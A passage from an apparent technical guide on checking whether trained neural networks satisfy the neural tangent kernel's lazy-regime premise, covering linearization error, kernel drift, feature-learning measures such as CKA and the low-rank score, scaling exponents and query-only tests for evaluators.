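| AlexNet on part of ImageNet | 53.8% | 35.2% | 18.6 | 57.0% | 39.2% | 17.8 |

At standard width, the gap on digits is 6 points, not the 0.5 points given in the comment. The linearized LeNet did about as well on digits as logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. This correction strengthens interstice's case that the kernel theory describes ordinary networks badly.

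The ImageNet subset had 13,000 training images and 500 test images of ten kinds of snake, and each result comes from a single run. Widening AlexNet narrowed the gap by 0.8 points, or four test images. This difference is no evidence that the wider network was closer to the kernel limit.

The linearized networks fitted even their training data badly, so part of each gap has little to do with how the two models generalize. At standard width, their training accuracy was 92.9% on the digits, 42.9% on CIFAR-10 and 54.7% on the snakes. LeNet has about 60,000 weights, and CIFAR-10 has 500,000 targets (50,000 images with ten outputs each), so a linear model of that size cannot fit them all. The wider networks had enough weights, but Samarin and colleagues suspect that the gradients for different images were too similar for gradient descent to fit the data in a reasonable time.

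The gap also depends on tuning. The linearized AlexNet trailed the ordinary network by about 25 points when trained with that network's settings. Raising the learning rate tenfold and adjusting the weight decay reduced the gap to about 18 points. Anyone who reports a gap should therefore tune the linearized network separately and give its training accuracy.

In a stricter test, Samarin and colleagues followed the outputs for individual digit images from step to step. At standard width, the outputs of the network and its twin diverged immediately. Wider networks matched their twins more closely, but even at five times the standard width the outputs did not stay close. They attribute the mismatch mainly to feature learning, though they could not rule out better agreement at a much smaller learning rate.

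Other studies compare a finite network with the infinite-width kernel, which is a different test because the kernel does not come from that network's own initial weights. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora et al., 2019) found that such a kernel scored only 6% below the matching convolutional network on CIFAR-10. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee et al., 2020), a larger study, found that kernel methods did worse than convolutional networks but better than fully connected ones. It also reports that the correspondence between finite and infinite networks breaks under large learning rates and weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training), both of which are easy to find in a training record.

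Since the accuracy gap can be positive or negative, it can also be close to zero by coincidence. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs. A small accuracy gap is therefore weak support for a regime premise, and a safety claim about particular inputs requires comparing the outputs on those inputs.

A linearized network can perform well even when the linearization error is large. In an appendix, Fort and colleagues linearized a partly trained wide residual network, trained the linear version and put the resulting weights back into the original network. Training reduced the linear version's error when they linearized late enough, but the original network did not improve at all. The Taylor expansion evidently no longer described the network accurately at those weights.

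### Computing the measures for large models

The full kernel is far too big to compute for a modern language model. For a model with 400 million weights, the gradients of a single output on 1,000 inputs take up about 1.6 terabytes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one passage of 1,000 tokens has 50 million outputs, and the kernel for that passage has 2.5 quadrillion entries. Training a linearized twin also takes a lot of compute. Samarin and colleagues needed one backward pass per output for every image, which is why they used only ten ImageNet classes.

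Linearization error takes much less computation to measure than kernel drift, so it is the natural test to run first on a large model. The term ∇f₀(x) · (θₜ − θ₀) is a derivative in a single direction. Forward-mode differentiation, a standard feature of machine-learning software, calculates it for all outputs at once in about the time it takes to run the model a few times.

The simplest way to reduce the computation for the kernel is to use fewer inputs and outputs. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), an early study of kernels in many architectures, compared slices of the kernel before and after training. With one output and 100 inputs, each checkpoint requires 100 backward passes and produces a table of 10,000 entries. The kernel is a sum of one table per layer, so a program can save memory by processing the layers one at a time. Keeping the separate tables shows which layers account for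 the drift.

A matrix-free method works with many more inputs because it never builds J or K. It only multiplies K by a vector v, using the fact that Kv = J(Jᵀv). One backward pass gives Jᵀv, and one forward-mode pass multiplies the result by J. If the entries of v are random signs, +1 or −1, then on average

‖K₀v‖² = ‖K₀‖² and (K₀v) · (Kₜv) = ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩

The formulas for kernel distance and relative kernel change require only these averages and the one for ‖Kₜ‖². In the two-input example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) cover every case apart from an overall sign. Multiplying them by K₀ gives (3, 3) and (1, −1), whose squared lengths average 10, which equals ‖K₀‖². Multiplying them by the flipped kernel gives (1, 1) and (3, −3). Each of these has a dot product of 6 with the corresponding K₀ result, so the kernel distance is again 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. In a large problem, the checker averages over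 a sample of random vectors, and the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of vectors.

Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Empirical NTK*, use randomized, matrix-free methods for an even larger object, the kernel over all of a network's internal activations as well as its outputs. They report that their software is several orders of magnitude faster than building the full kernel. They also prove that the kernel splits exactly into simpler factors, one of which needs no gradients at all. That factor comes from the way a gradient step changes a weight matrix. Suppose the matrix multiplies the activation vector vⱼ for input j, and δⱼ is the error signal that comes back to its output. One step then changes the output for input i by

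−η Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) δⱼ

The similarities vᵢ · vⱼ depend only on the activations, which a forward pass produces. The remaining factors describe how changes in one layer affect the others.

Hazelden and colleagues checked this factorization on pretrained Pythia language models with 70 million to 410 million weights. Their theory describes the kernel at one moment in training, so confirming it on a finished model gives no evidence about how much the kernel drifts during training. The experiment shows that randomized kernel calculations are practical for language models of this size. Testing the regime premise would require repeating these calculations at the reference checkpoint and later ones, with the same inputs and random vectors.

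### When the reference is a late checkpoint

The choice of reference checkpoint can reverse the apparent result of a drift measurement. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to train transformers faster by selecting the most useful examples. To support their theory, they tracked the empirical NTK of a vision transformer, which processes images, on ten training inputs for 800 epochs. Its difference from what they call the canonical kernel fell sharply within 50 epochs and stayed near zero, and the table of kernel values looked almost the same from epoch 219 to the end. They conclude that the kernel converges within 50 to 200 epochs.

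The sharp fall points to rich training in the early epochs. The canonical kernel in this theory is the one that the network's kernel approaches during training, not the one it starts with, so the fall means that the initial kernel was far from the final one. In a lazy network, the kernel would have stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues note that the constant-kernel result assumes infinite width, and they study a changing kernel for that reason.

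The two-input example shows the same effect. Suppose the off-diagonal signs flip by epoch 50 and nothing changes afterwards. The distance from the final kernel falls from 0.4 to 0, so the kernel looks stable on the plot. The distance from the initial kernel, which is the only one of the two that tests the premise of the NTK theorem, rises from 0 to 0.4.

A kernel that settles can still support a narrower argument about training from epoch 200 onward, starting from the function the network had learned by then. That argument would need more than ten inputs. It would also need a measured linearization error for the later epochs, because Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary training can keep its advantage after the kernel slows down. The checker should also find out why the kernel settled, since any kernel stops changing once the learning rate is close to zero. The published schedule implies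 that the learning rate at epoch 219 was still above 80% of its peak, so a low learning rate was not the reason here.

The safest practice is to compute the kernel distance between every pair of saved checkpoints, including the initial weights, as Fort and colleagues did for their main networks. The distances from the initial weights test the NTK premise, and the distances among late checkpoints show whether the kernel has settled.

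## Measuring feature change, and how the measures mislead

Measuring kernel drift takes a gradient for every input. Tracking the features directly takes less compute, because one forward pass gives all the activations for an input, and most of the common measures use only the last hidden layer. These measures respond to different kinds of change, and some indicate rich training in a network that has learned almost nothing.

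### The measures and their formulas

Let H be the matrix of last-layer activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The feature kernel K = HHᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows. K is the part of the NTK that comes from the output layer's weights, so a large change in K normally means that the NTK has changed too. A stable K is weaker evidence that the NTK is stable, because the parts that come from earlier layers may have changed.

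Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two kernels K and L over the same inputs:

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K̃, L̃⟩ / (‖K̃‖ ‖L̃‖)

K̃ is the kernel computed after subtracting each neuron's average activation over the inputs, and L̃ is the same for L. Apart from this centering, CKA is one minus the kernel distance. CKA(K₀, Kₜ) measures feature change as the similarity between the initial and current features. Like the kernel distance, it ignores overall size. It approaches 0 if the new pattern is unrelated to the old one, and stays at 1 if neurons only exchange roles, because the dot products between the inputs' activations stay the same.

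Kernel-target alignment measures whether inputs with similar targets also have similar features or gradients. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, give it as

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

where y lists the targets and K can be the feature kernel or the NTK. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, divide by the trace of K instead of its norm. They found that the alignment of the final NTK on test data rose with stronger feature learning and with more training examples. The choice of divisor matters when comparing papers. For a kernel with 1,000 equal eigenvalues, the alignment is about 0.03 by the first formula and 0.001 by the other.

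The weight norm ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Small initial weights often lead to rich training, so some researchers take a small final norm as a sign of rich training. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) object in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* that this reverses cause and effect. A related measure, the relative weight change ‖θₜ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖, responds to any movement of the weights, including uniform shrinking.

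Class separation comes from research on neural collapse, a state late in training in which the activations for each class bunch together around a single point. Its usual formula is

NC1 = Tr(Σ_b† Σ_W)

Σ_W describes how activations scatter within each class, Σ_b describes how the class averages differ, and † marks a generalized inverse. If the class averages have a variance of 4 along some direction and the activations within each class have a variance of 1, that direction contributes 0.25. The measure falls towards 0 as the activations of each class collapse to a single point. It has no upper limit and requires class labels.

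Nam and colleagues' own measure, the low-rank score, needs neither labels nor an initial checkpoint. In rich training, networks tend to keep only as many features as their outputs require, so a classifier with ten classes may end up with about ten important directions in a layer of a thousand neurons. The score compares the feature kernel with an ideal kernel P that contains only the directions the C outputs use, all with equal strength:

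D_LR = 1 − CKA(K, P)

A score of 0 is the richest possible. If the features vary equally in k directions, including the C directions that the outputs use, the score is 1 − √(C/k). With ten outputs (C = 10), the score is 0.5 when k = 40 and 0.9 when k = 1,000.

### Two definitions of feature learning

Some disagreements between the measures are really disagreements about what counts as feature learning. Bordelon and colleagues set out two definitions:

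- Definition A: a network learns features if it leaves the lazy regime, so that its empirical NTK changes noticeably during training.
- Definition B: a network learns useful features if its kernel-target alignment rises above its initial value.

They add that a network can meet both definitions without improving any faster as training continues.

An argument that relies on the NTK becomes doubtful once the network meets definition A, whether or not the change was useful. Definition B suits arguments about what a network has learned, but the result depends on the inputs used to measure it. On training data, alignment also rises when the network learns a feature that happens to predict the training labels but is useless elsewhere. Atanasov and colleagues computed alignment on test data, which is safer.

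### Changes that CKA barely registers

CKA weights each direction by its share of the whole kernel, so it can miss a large change in a few directions. Suppose the centered initial kernel has 1,000 equal eigenvalues of 1, and training raises one of them to 5. The norm of the kernel goes from √1,000 ≈ 31.6 to √1,024 = 32, and the overlap between the two kernels is 999 + 5 = 1,004. Then

CKA = 1,004 / (31.6 × 32) ≈ 0.992

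If the kernel is the NTK, the network now learns that direction five times as fast, even though it looks lazy. If the target lies along that direction, kernel-target alignment has risen from 0.03 to 0.16. Changes in directions with small eigenvalues are even easier to miss. If a kernel has one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred of 1, training can replace all hundred small directions with unrelated ones, and CKA will still be 0.99.

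Theory gives a reason to expect such changes. Bordelon and colleagues analysed a simplified model, equivalent to a two-layer linear network, and found that early feature learning adds a spike to the NTK (a single growing direction that points towards the target) and increases all the existing eigenvalues by a common factor. CKA may barely detect the spike, and by design it is unaffected by the common growth. In this model, the common growth is the main reason that feature learning speeds up training on hard tasks. A report of CKA should therefore also give the relative kernel change, which includes changes in size, and the kernel's alignment with the target that the safety claim concerns.

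### Two tests with known answers

Nam and colleagues compared the measures in two situations where they knew what the result should be. In the first, they trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits for 200 epochs with strong weight decay and a learning rate of one millionth. The weights shrank almost to zero, and the network learned almost nothing. In the second, they divided the training targets by α, which acts much like the output scale, so training should become lazier as α grows. For every measure in the table, a lower value is supposed to mean richer training.

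| Measure | Weight decay: start | Weight decay: end | α = 0.2 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank score | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| CKA with initial features | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Squared weight norm | 3,100 | 0.000022 | 3,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Class separation | 120,000 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 23,000 | 3,200 | 810 |
| Training accuracy | 10.0% | 10.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
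| Test accuracy | 9.85% | 10.0% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 88.3% |

Under weight decay, the three older measures all fell, which would normally indicate rich training, while the low-rank score rose. When the experimenters scaled the targets, only the low-rank score increased steadily with α. Class separation moved steadily in the wrong direction, the weight norm hardly changed, and CKA had no clear trend because its value at α = 20 is uncertain by about 0.018.

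Class separation failed partly because of how Nam and colleagues computed it. Inverting Σ_b is numerically unstable, so they first added 0.0001 to its diagonal. The averages of ten classes can differ in at most nine directions. In all other directions, the formula multiplies the scatter within classes by 10,000. The reported values are close to 10,000 times the total scatter. After weight decay, for example, the scatter was 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the measure was 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. In these tests, class separation therefore mostly tracked the absolute size of the activations, which shrinks along with the weights or the targets. Anyone who uses this measure should report the added constant and check whether the result depends on it.

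CKA did better as a test of an NTK premise than the comparison suggests. In the weight-decay run the features did change, so a theory with fixed features does not describe that network, even though the change reflected no learning. In the scaling test, CKA was below 0.07 at every α, so the features had moved far from their starting pattern even in the laziest run. That run's low-rank score of 0.56 is close to the 0.59 of the untrained network in the other test, and a reader could easily mistake it for evidence of the lazy regime. A high low-rank score shows only that the network lacks the compact features typical of rich training, not that its features stayed where they started.

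### What the low-rank score leaves out

Nam and colleagues left the NTK out of their comparison because they considered it "computationally infeasible even for moderate vision models". They say the computation needed grows with the square of the number of weights, but for a fixed sample of inputs it grows only linearly, and Fort and colleagues had already measured the kernel of a residual network. Without the NTK in the comparison, the paper does not show whether the low-rank score agrees with kernel drift, which someone checking an NTK premise needs to know.

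The score also covers only the last hidden layer. Nam and colleagues found that earlier layers added little, but they caution that the score has no clear theoretical meaning there, because later layers transform those features nonlinearly. Their theory assumes squared loss and balanced targets, such as classes of equal size. They note that natural language targets are far from balanced.

The score can also mislead for language models, because its definition assumes that a layer has many more neurons than the network has outputs. A language model may have 50,000 possible next tokens and only a few thousand neurons in its last hidden layer, so the outputs generally use every direction the features have. The ideal kernel P then contains all of those directions, and the score measures only how evenly the features are spread among them, so a low value would not indicate rich training.

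### Grokking as a test

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. It is a useful test because training accuracy is the same before and after the network generalizes. Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. At step 200, it was right on 100% of the training examples and 5.2% of new ones, and its low-rank score was 0.51. By step 3,000, it was right on 99.8% of new examples, and its score had fallen to 0.11. Someone who measured only at step 200, when training looked finished, would have missed the change.

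Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain how features can keep changing after a network has fitted its data. Weight decay keeps pulling the outputs towards zero, so some error remains even when the network gets every training label right. In a network with one hidden layer, no bias terms and a fixed kernel, the share of a target component that remains unfitted is

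2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the suitably normalized strength of the weight decay and Λ is the kernel eigenvalue for that component. If Λ is 100 times λ, about 2% remains. If Λ is only twice λ, half remains. In a real network, this leftover error goes on changing the kernel. Pracher and colleagues trained such a network on addition modulo 97 and saw the periodic patterns that solve the task grow stronger in its NTK between updates 3,000 and 20,000. Training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time.

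Grokking alone does not prove that a network learned features. Pracher and colleagues cite *To Grok Grokking* (2026), which proves that ridge regression, a linear method with fixed features, can also grok. In Pracher and colleagues' theory and experiments, the grokking delay is inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay. Linear models can follow the same rule, so the timing does not prove feature learning either.

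Kernel drift and activation measures can also change at different times. Pracher and colleagues cite a 2024 workshop paper, *Delays in Generalization Match Delayed Changes in Representational Geometry*, in which a large change in the NTK came before the activation changes that tracked generalization more closely. At a checkpoint between the two changes, correct measurements would show large kernel drift and small feature change.

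### Rich training can produce worse features

The low-rank score measures how compactly a network represents its outputs, not whether its features will work on new data. Nam and colleagues showed this by writing the correct label into the first ten pixels of every training image of a digit and a random label into the same pixels of every test image. A four-layer network trained in the ordinary way learned to use those pixels to classify the images. Its low-rank score was 0.0087, close to the richest possible, but its test accuracy was 10.0%, no better than guessing. When they trained only the last layer, leaving the other features random, the score was 0.63 and the test accuracy was 74.4%. The random features captured the whole image, so the network could not rely on the label pixels alone.

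Training can be rich even when the labels have no pattern to learn. An 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures scored 0.031 with correct labels, 0.042 with 10% of them shuffled and 0.034 with all of them shuffled (lower is richer). Its test accuracies were 95.0%, 66.1% and 9.5%, respectively. In other experiments, richness and accuracy increased together. Adding batch normalization, which rescales activations using the statistics of each training batch, lowered a VGG-16 image classifier's score from 0.66 to 0.073 and raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 21.7% to 72.0%.

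Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, separate the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features. They measure quality by how much the network outperforms its own NTK after training on m examples:

Δ(m) = test error of the NTK − test error of the network

Strength here is one minus the CKA between the initial and final NTK. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it did not differ between training on correct labels and training on shuffled ones. For fully connected networks learning staircase functions, in which simple terms make the complex ones easier to learn, strength was higher with correct labels from about 3,000 examples onward. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but left the test error largely the same. Because strength can change this much without a matching change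 in test error, it is a poor predictor of generalization.

Shuffling the labels is an easy control for a checker to run. If a measure gives the same value for a network trained on shuffled labels as for the original network, the measure can't support a claim that the original network learned something true about its task. It can still support or refute a claim that the features stayed fixed.

### Geometry in place of the lazy–rich split

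Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that a single scale from lazy to rich hides important differences, and propose describing the shape of the activations instead. The activations for all inputs of one class form a cloud, which they call a manifold. Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear classifier can separate these clouds. It is roughly the number of classes divided by the smallest number of dimensions in which the clouds remain separable after a random projection. An approximate formula relates it to a cloud's dimension D and its radius R, measured relative to the distance of its center from the origin:

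capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.4, so a network can improve by reducing either one. In Chou and colleagues' two-layer networks, moderately rich training reduced both. With very rich training, the dimension fell further but the radius grew again.

They also varied how hard the classes were to separate at the start, and found that the alignment between features and labels ranked the quality of the initial features incorrectly, while capacity ranked it correctly. Measures of change have a different weakness, which appeared in small recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks. Networks that started with simpler connections changed more in training, but all the networks reached about the same capacity. The amount of change depended on the quality of the initial features and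 did not indicate the quality of the final ones.

Very rich training also made features less useful for other tasks. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 to different degrees of richness, then trained a new output layer for CIFAR-100 on the same features. As training became richer, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose and then fell sharply, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving. The CIFAR-100 clouds had grown in radius in the VGG-11 classifier and in dimension in a residual network. As with kernel drift, the measurements therefore have to include the kind of inputs the safety claim concerns.

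Capacity doesn't replace the other measures for checking a regime premise. It requires class labels, which open-ended text generation does not have. It is also linked to performance. Chou and colleagues prove that, after one gradient step in a two-layer model, accuracy increases with capacity. Nam and colleagues designed their score to avoid such a link. Two networks with very different features can also have the same capacity, so a stable capacity does not show that the features stayed fixed.

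### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the features keep their initial pattern? | CKA with the initial features | Barely registers large changes in a few directions and ignores overall size |
| Did the kernel turn towards the task? | Kernel-target alignment, on test data | Can misjudge the quality of initial features; on training data, also rises for shortcuts |
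| Did the weights move? | Relative weight change | Weight decay can move them without any learning |
| Did training favour small weights? | Weight norm | Small weights can encourage rich training but are not evidence of it |
| Did each class collapse to a point? | Class separation (NC1) | Can depend on a stabilizing constant and on the size of the activations |
| Does the last layer have only the features its outputs need? | Low-rank score | Covers one layer and assumes few, balanced outputs; a high score does not show fixed features |
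| Are the classes easy to separate? | Manifold capacity | Requires class labels and does not show whether features changed |
| Did feature learning improve predictions? | Error gap between the NTK and the network | Requires solving the kernel regression; a small gap does not show fixed features |

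## Testing predictions when the weights are not available or the measures disagree

Measuring kernel drift or feature change usually requires weights from at least two points in training, which an outside evaluator rarely has. Even with those weights, the measures may disagree. In both cases, it can help to test indirectly whether the theory applies, by choosing an observable result that the theory predicts inside its regime and that fails outside it, then checking whether the network shows that result.

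A test helps to decide between two theories only if they give its result different probabilities. Suppose the kernel theory and a feature-learning theory each give a 90% chance that a network will read digits with 98% accuracy. Observing that accuracy leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the feature-learning theory had instead given a 10% chance, the same observation would multiply the odds in favour of the kernel theory by nine.

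For this reason, equal accuracy on an easy task is weak evidence. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, found that the NTK matched or beat trained networks on smooth target functions. Small datasets also hide the difference, because a network can fit a few examples without moving far from its initial weights. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found that ordinary networks outperformed their linearized versions mostly on larger datasets.

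A gap in accuracy can also have more than one cause. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, generated data from an NTK and trained networks of width 10,000 on it. The networks' average error was 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two, compared with about 0.063 for regression with the matching kernels. They conclude that the equivalence between networks and kernels does not hold well in practice. But the kernel formula assumes training to convergence, and a network that stopped earlier would show a similar gap. The deeper network also trained for twice as many epochs, so its lower error may not be due to the extra layer.

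### How error falls with data and compute

Comparing models at one dataset size can mislead, because the better model at 1,000 examples may be the worse one at 100,000. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how fast the error falls as the dataset grows. If the error on n examples is proportional to n^(−s), a larger s means the error falls faster as n grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a set of generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. They gave the network the NTK scaling so that all three models would agree at infinite width.

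| Model | Exponent s | Reduction in error from 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | 2.3-fold |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 2.7-fold |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 4.1-fold |

The network kept its advantage at widths from 16 to 1,024 and with a learning rate ten times lower. With a fixed training set, widening the network far enough made it less accurate and brought it closer to the infinite-width kernel, as the theory requires.

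Bordelon and colleagues worked out when feature learning should change the exponent. In their simplified model, the eigenvalues of the initial kernel fall as k^(−α), and the part of the target beyond the first k components falls as k^(−αβ). The number β measures how easily the initial kernel can learn the task. With a large enough network, the loss after t training steps falls as

- t^(−β) in the lazy regime
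- t^(−2β/(1+β)) in the rich regime, if β is below 1
- t^(−β) in the rich regime, if β is above 1

For a hard task with β = 0.5, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67. Training 100 times as long cuts the loss about 22-fold in a rich network, compared with 10-fold in a lazy one. As β approaches zero, feature learning nearly doubles the exponent.

If a developer divides a compute budget optimally between network size and training steps, the loss falls as a power of compute with these exponents:

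| Task | Lazy | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: β < 1 | αβ/(α + 1) | 2αβ/(α(1 + β) + 2) |
| Easy: 1 < β < 2 − 1/α | αβ/(αβ + 1) | The same |
| Very easy: β > 2 − 1/α | 1 − 1/(2α) | The same |

With α = 2 and β = 0.5, the exponents are 0.33 and 0.40. Feature learning can still lower the loss on an easy task by a constant factor, so an evaluator has to compare the slopes of the loss curves rather than the loss values.

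The rich formula for training time matched four-layer ReLU networks that learned functions on a circle, and networks trained on a million generated digits. On CIFAR-5m, the loss followed the formula at first, then fell faster than predicted. This is even further from the lazy prediction, but it shows that the rich formula is not exact either. The model also assumes squared loss and plain SGD, which most large models do not use.

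An exponent alone does not show whether a network is in the rich or lazy regime. A loss that falls as t^(−0.67) fits both a rich network with β = 0.5 and a lazy one with β = 0.67, so the evaluator must first estimate β from the initial kernel and the target. Similar exponents also do not imply similar changes inside the network. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) reports that adding parameters and adding data gave similar exponents but affected the NTK in opposite ways.

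### Tasks that a network can learn from few examples

In a sparse parity task, each input is a string of n random bits, and the label says whether k particular bits contain an even or an odd number of ones. The learner does not know which bits matter. According to *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), any fixed kernel needs on the order of n^k examples to reach a low error. For three relevant bits out of 50, n^k is 125,000. A network that learns features needs far fewer examples because it can pick out the relevant bits. For k = 2, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) cites a proof that the number of examples needed falls from order n² to order n once training leaves the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, although the proof assumes enormous networks. In Ganguli and Constantinescu's experiments, an ordinary two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude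 below the NTK's.

A developer can turn this into a test by training a new network with the same settings on a parity task, using far fewer than n^k examples. If the network predicts new examples well, those settings do not produce lazy training on that task. Failure is less informative, because the optimizer may miss a solution that a rich network could represent. Ganguli and Constantinescu give the example of a sawtooth function that a network with L layers can represent exactly. With L = 10, the function has 512 peaks, and the NTK needs on the order of 4^L examples, or about a million. The best possible method needs a number of examples that grows only polynomially with L, but gradient descent usually fails to find the sawtooth even at moderate depth, so failing to learn it is not evidence of lazy training.

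### How predictions vary across random seeds

The kernel theory also predicts how a network's output at a given input varies across copies trained from different random seeds. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that, with squared loss and infinite width, the outputs start out Gaussian and remain Gaussian after training, because training acts on them only through a fixed linear formula. Two separate clusters of outputs would contradict this prediction.

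*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found clusters of this kind in test scores. The researchers replaced the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, with random weights and continued training. They did this 80 times, with multiple-choice questions making up 10% of the data. Some copies scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test because they had not learned the answer format, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

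This experiment did not test kernel theory, and it would not settle whether the theory applies to these models. Accuracy and loss depend nonlinearly on the outputs, so either can form clusters when the outputs do not. The copies also started mostly from pretrained weights. A proper test would plot the raw output for individual inputs. Even then, a Gaussian shape would only weakly support the regime premise, since rich networks can also produce one.

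The size of the variation is harder to use. Geiger and colleagues found that the variance fell in proportion to 1/width in both regimes. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues saw the same trend in networks with the μP scaling (*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, 2023). A variance that shrinks with width is therefore not evidence of lazy training. Atanasov and colleagues did find that, at a given amount of data, averaging the predictions of 20 networks removed a larger share of the error in lazy networks than in rich ones. To use this difference, a developer needs a deliberately lazy version of the network for comparison.

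### Three benefits that the kernel theory promised

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested predictions that people had already used to design algorithms. If wide networks behave like kernel methods, they should be easier to optimize, give reliable uncertainty estimates, and forget less when they learn new tasks.

The optimization claim is about natural gradient descent, which uses information about the curvature of the problem to take better steps. Earlier work proved that it converges fast if the initial kernel has no zero eigenvalue on the training data and the gradients change little near the initial weights. Wenger and colleagues checked both conditions on a two-layer network with 16 synthetic data points, on networks with three and five layers, and on a ten-layer residual network with 400 CIFAR-10 images. All the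 networks met the first condition at modest widths, but none met the second, which requires a measure of gradient change to stay below 0.5. The two-layer network failed it even at a width of 10 million, and the residual network missed it by many orders of magnitude. More data made the failure worse. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the proof doesn't guarantee fast convergence for these networks, but the method may still be fast on them.

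To test uncertainty, they used bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. An algorithm called NeuralUCB chooses the action with the highest value of

predicted reward + γ × uncertainty

A larger γ makes the program explore more. Kernel theory gives a formula for γ, with a proof of near-optimal performance. On six standard datasets, with networks of width 100 and 1,024, the formula gave values so large that the program explored almost all the time. It outperformed only random choice, and the extra width made no visible difference. A constant γ of 0.01 did best, but nobody could have known that value in advance. A standard Bayesian method for choosing the scale of the uncertainty came close to the best result. That method also used the empirical NTK, taken at the trained weights, so the failure lies in the infinite-width formula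 and not in every use of the kernel.

Wenger and colleagues tested forgetting by training networks on sequences of 5 to 20 tasks. In a two-layer network learning rotated digits, greater width reduced both forgetting and the relative movement of the weights, as the theory predicts. Ten-layer residual networks trained for 5 epochs per task also seemed to forget less as width increased, but mainly because they had not learned the tasks well. With 50 epochs per task, greater width did not reduce forgetting, and the weights moved a long way at every width tested.

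The study covers current architectures at practical widths, and Wenger and colleagues do not rule out that much wider networks would behave as predicted. In a follow-up, *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) explain the result on forgetting. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, so that a network would not score well merely because it had learned little. Width reduced forgetting under the NTK scaling but not under μP. When they repeated the earlier experiment, longer training moved the kernel further from its starting point. Forgetting that falls with width is therefore a useful sign of lazy training, provided the networks have learned each task properly.

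### Right about order, wrong about accuracy

A theory can mispredict how well a network performs and still correctly predict which tasks are harder for the network to learn. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced their labels with patterns based on eigenfunctions of the initial NTK. The kernel theory predicts that patterns with smaller eigenvalues are harder to learn. Three kinds of network did take longer to fit the data and were less accurate as the eigenvalues decreased.

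The accuracies differed greatly. On the 400th pattern, an 18-layer residual network scored 64.7% and its linearized version scored 92.8%. Ordinary training had quickly aligned the kernel more closely with the training labels, which helped the network fit those labels faster but hurt its performance on new pictures. When the labels came from simple linear rules, the ordinary networks did much better than the linearized ones, but the kernel again predicted the order of difficulty.

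In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) also found that fully connected networks in the rich regime learned polynomial functions of CIFAR-5m images in the order that kernel theory predicts. Bordelon and colleagues' formula predicts that if one architecture has a higher β than another on some task, it learns faster in both regimes, though they say this prediction needs more testing.

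The NTK's ranking of tasks by difficulty can fail on sparse parities. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all input bits alike, so a single three-bit parity is as hard for it as a random mixture of all possible three-bit parities. For a network that learns features, the single parity can be far easier. An argument that training will produce one behaviour before another may therefore hold outside the lazy regime, but only if someone has checked the predicted order on tasks with similar structure. A correct ranking does not support an argument that needs an error rate below 1%.

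### What an evaluator can test with queries alone

Most of these tests require training new networks. An evaluator who can only send inputs to a deployed model and read its outputs has few options.

| Test | What it requires | Possible with queries alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Error against data or compute | Models that differ only in data or compute, and an estimate of β | No |
| Sparse parity from few examples | A new network trained with the developer's settings | No |
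| Distribution across seeds | Many copies trained from different seeds | No |
| Forgetting against width | Networks of several widths trained on a sequence of tasks | No |
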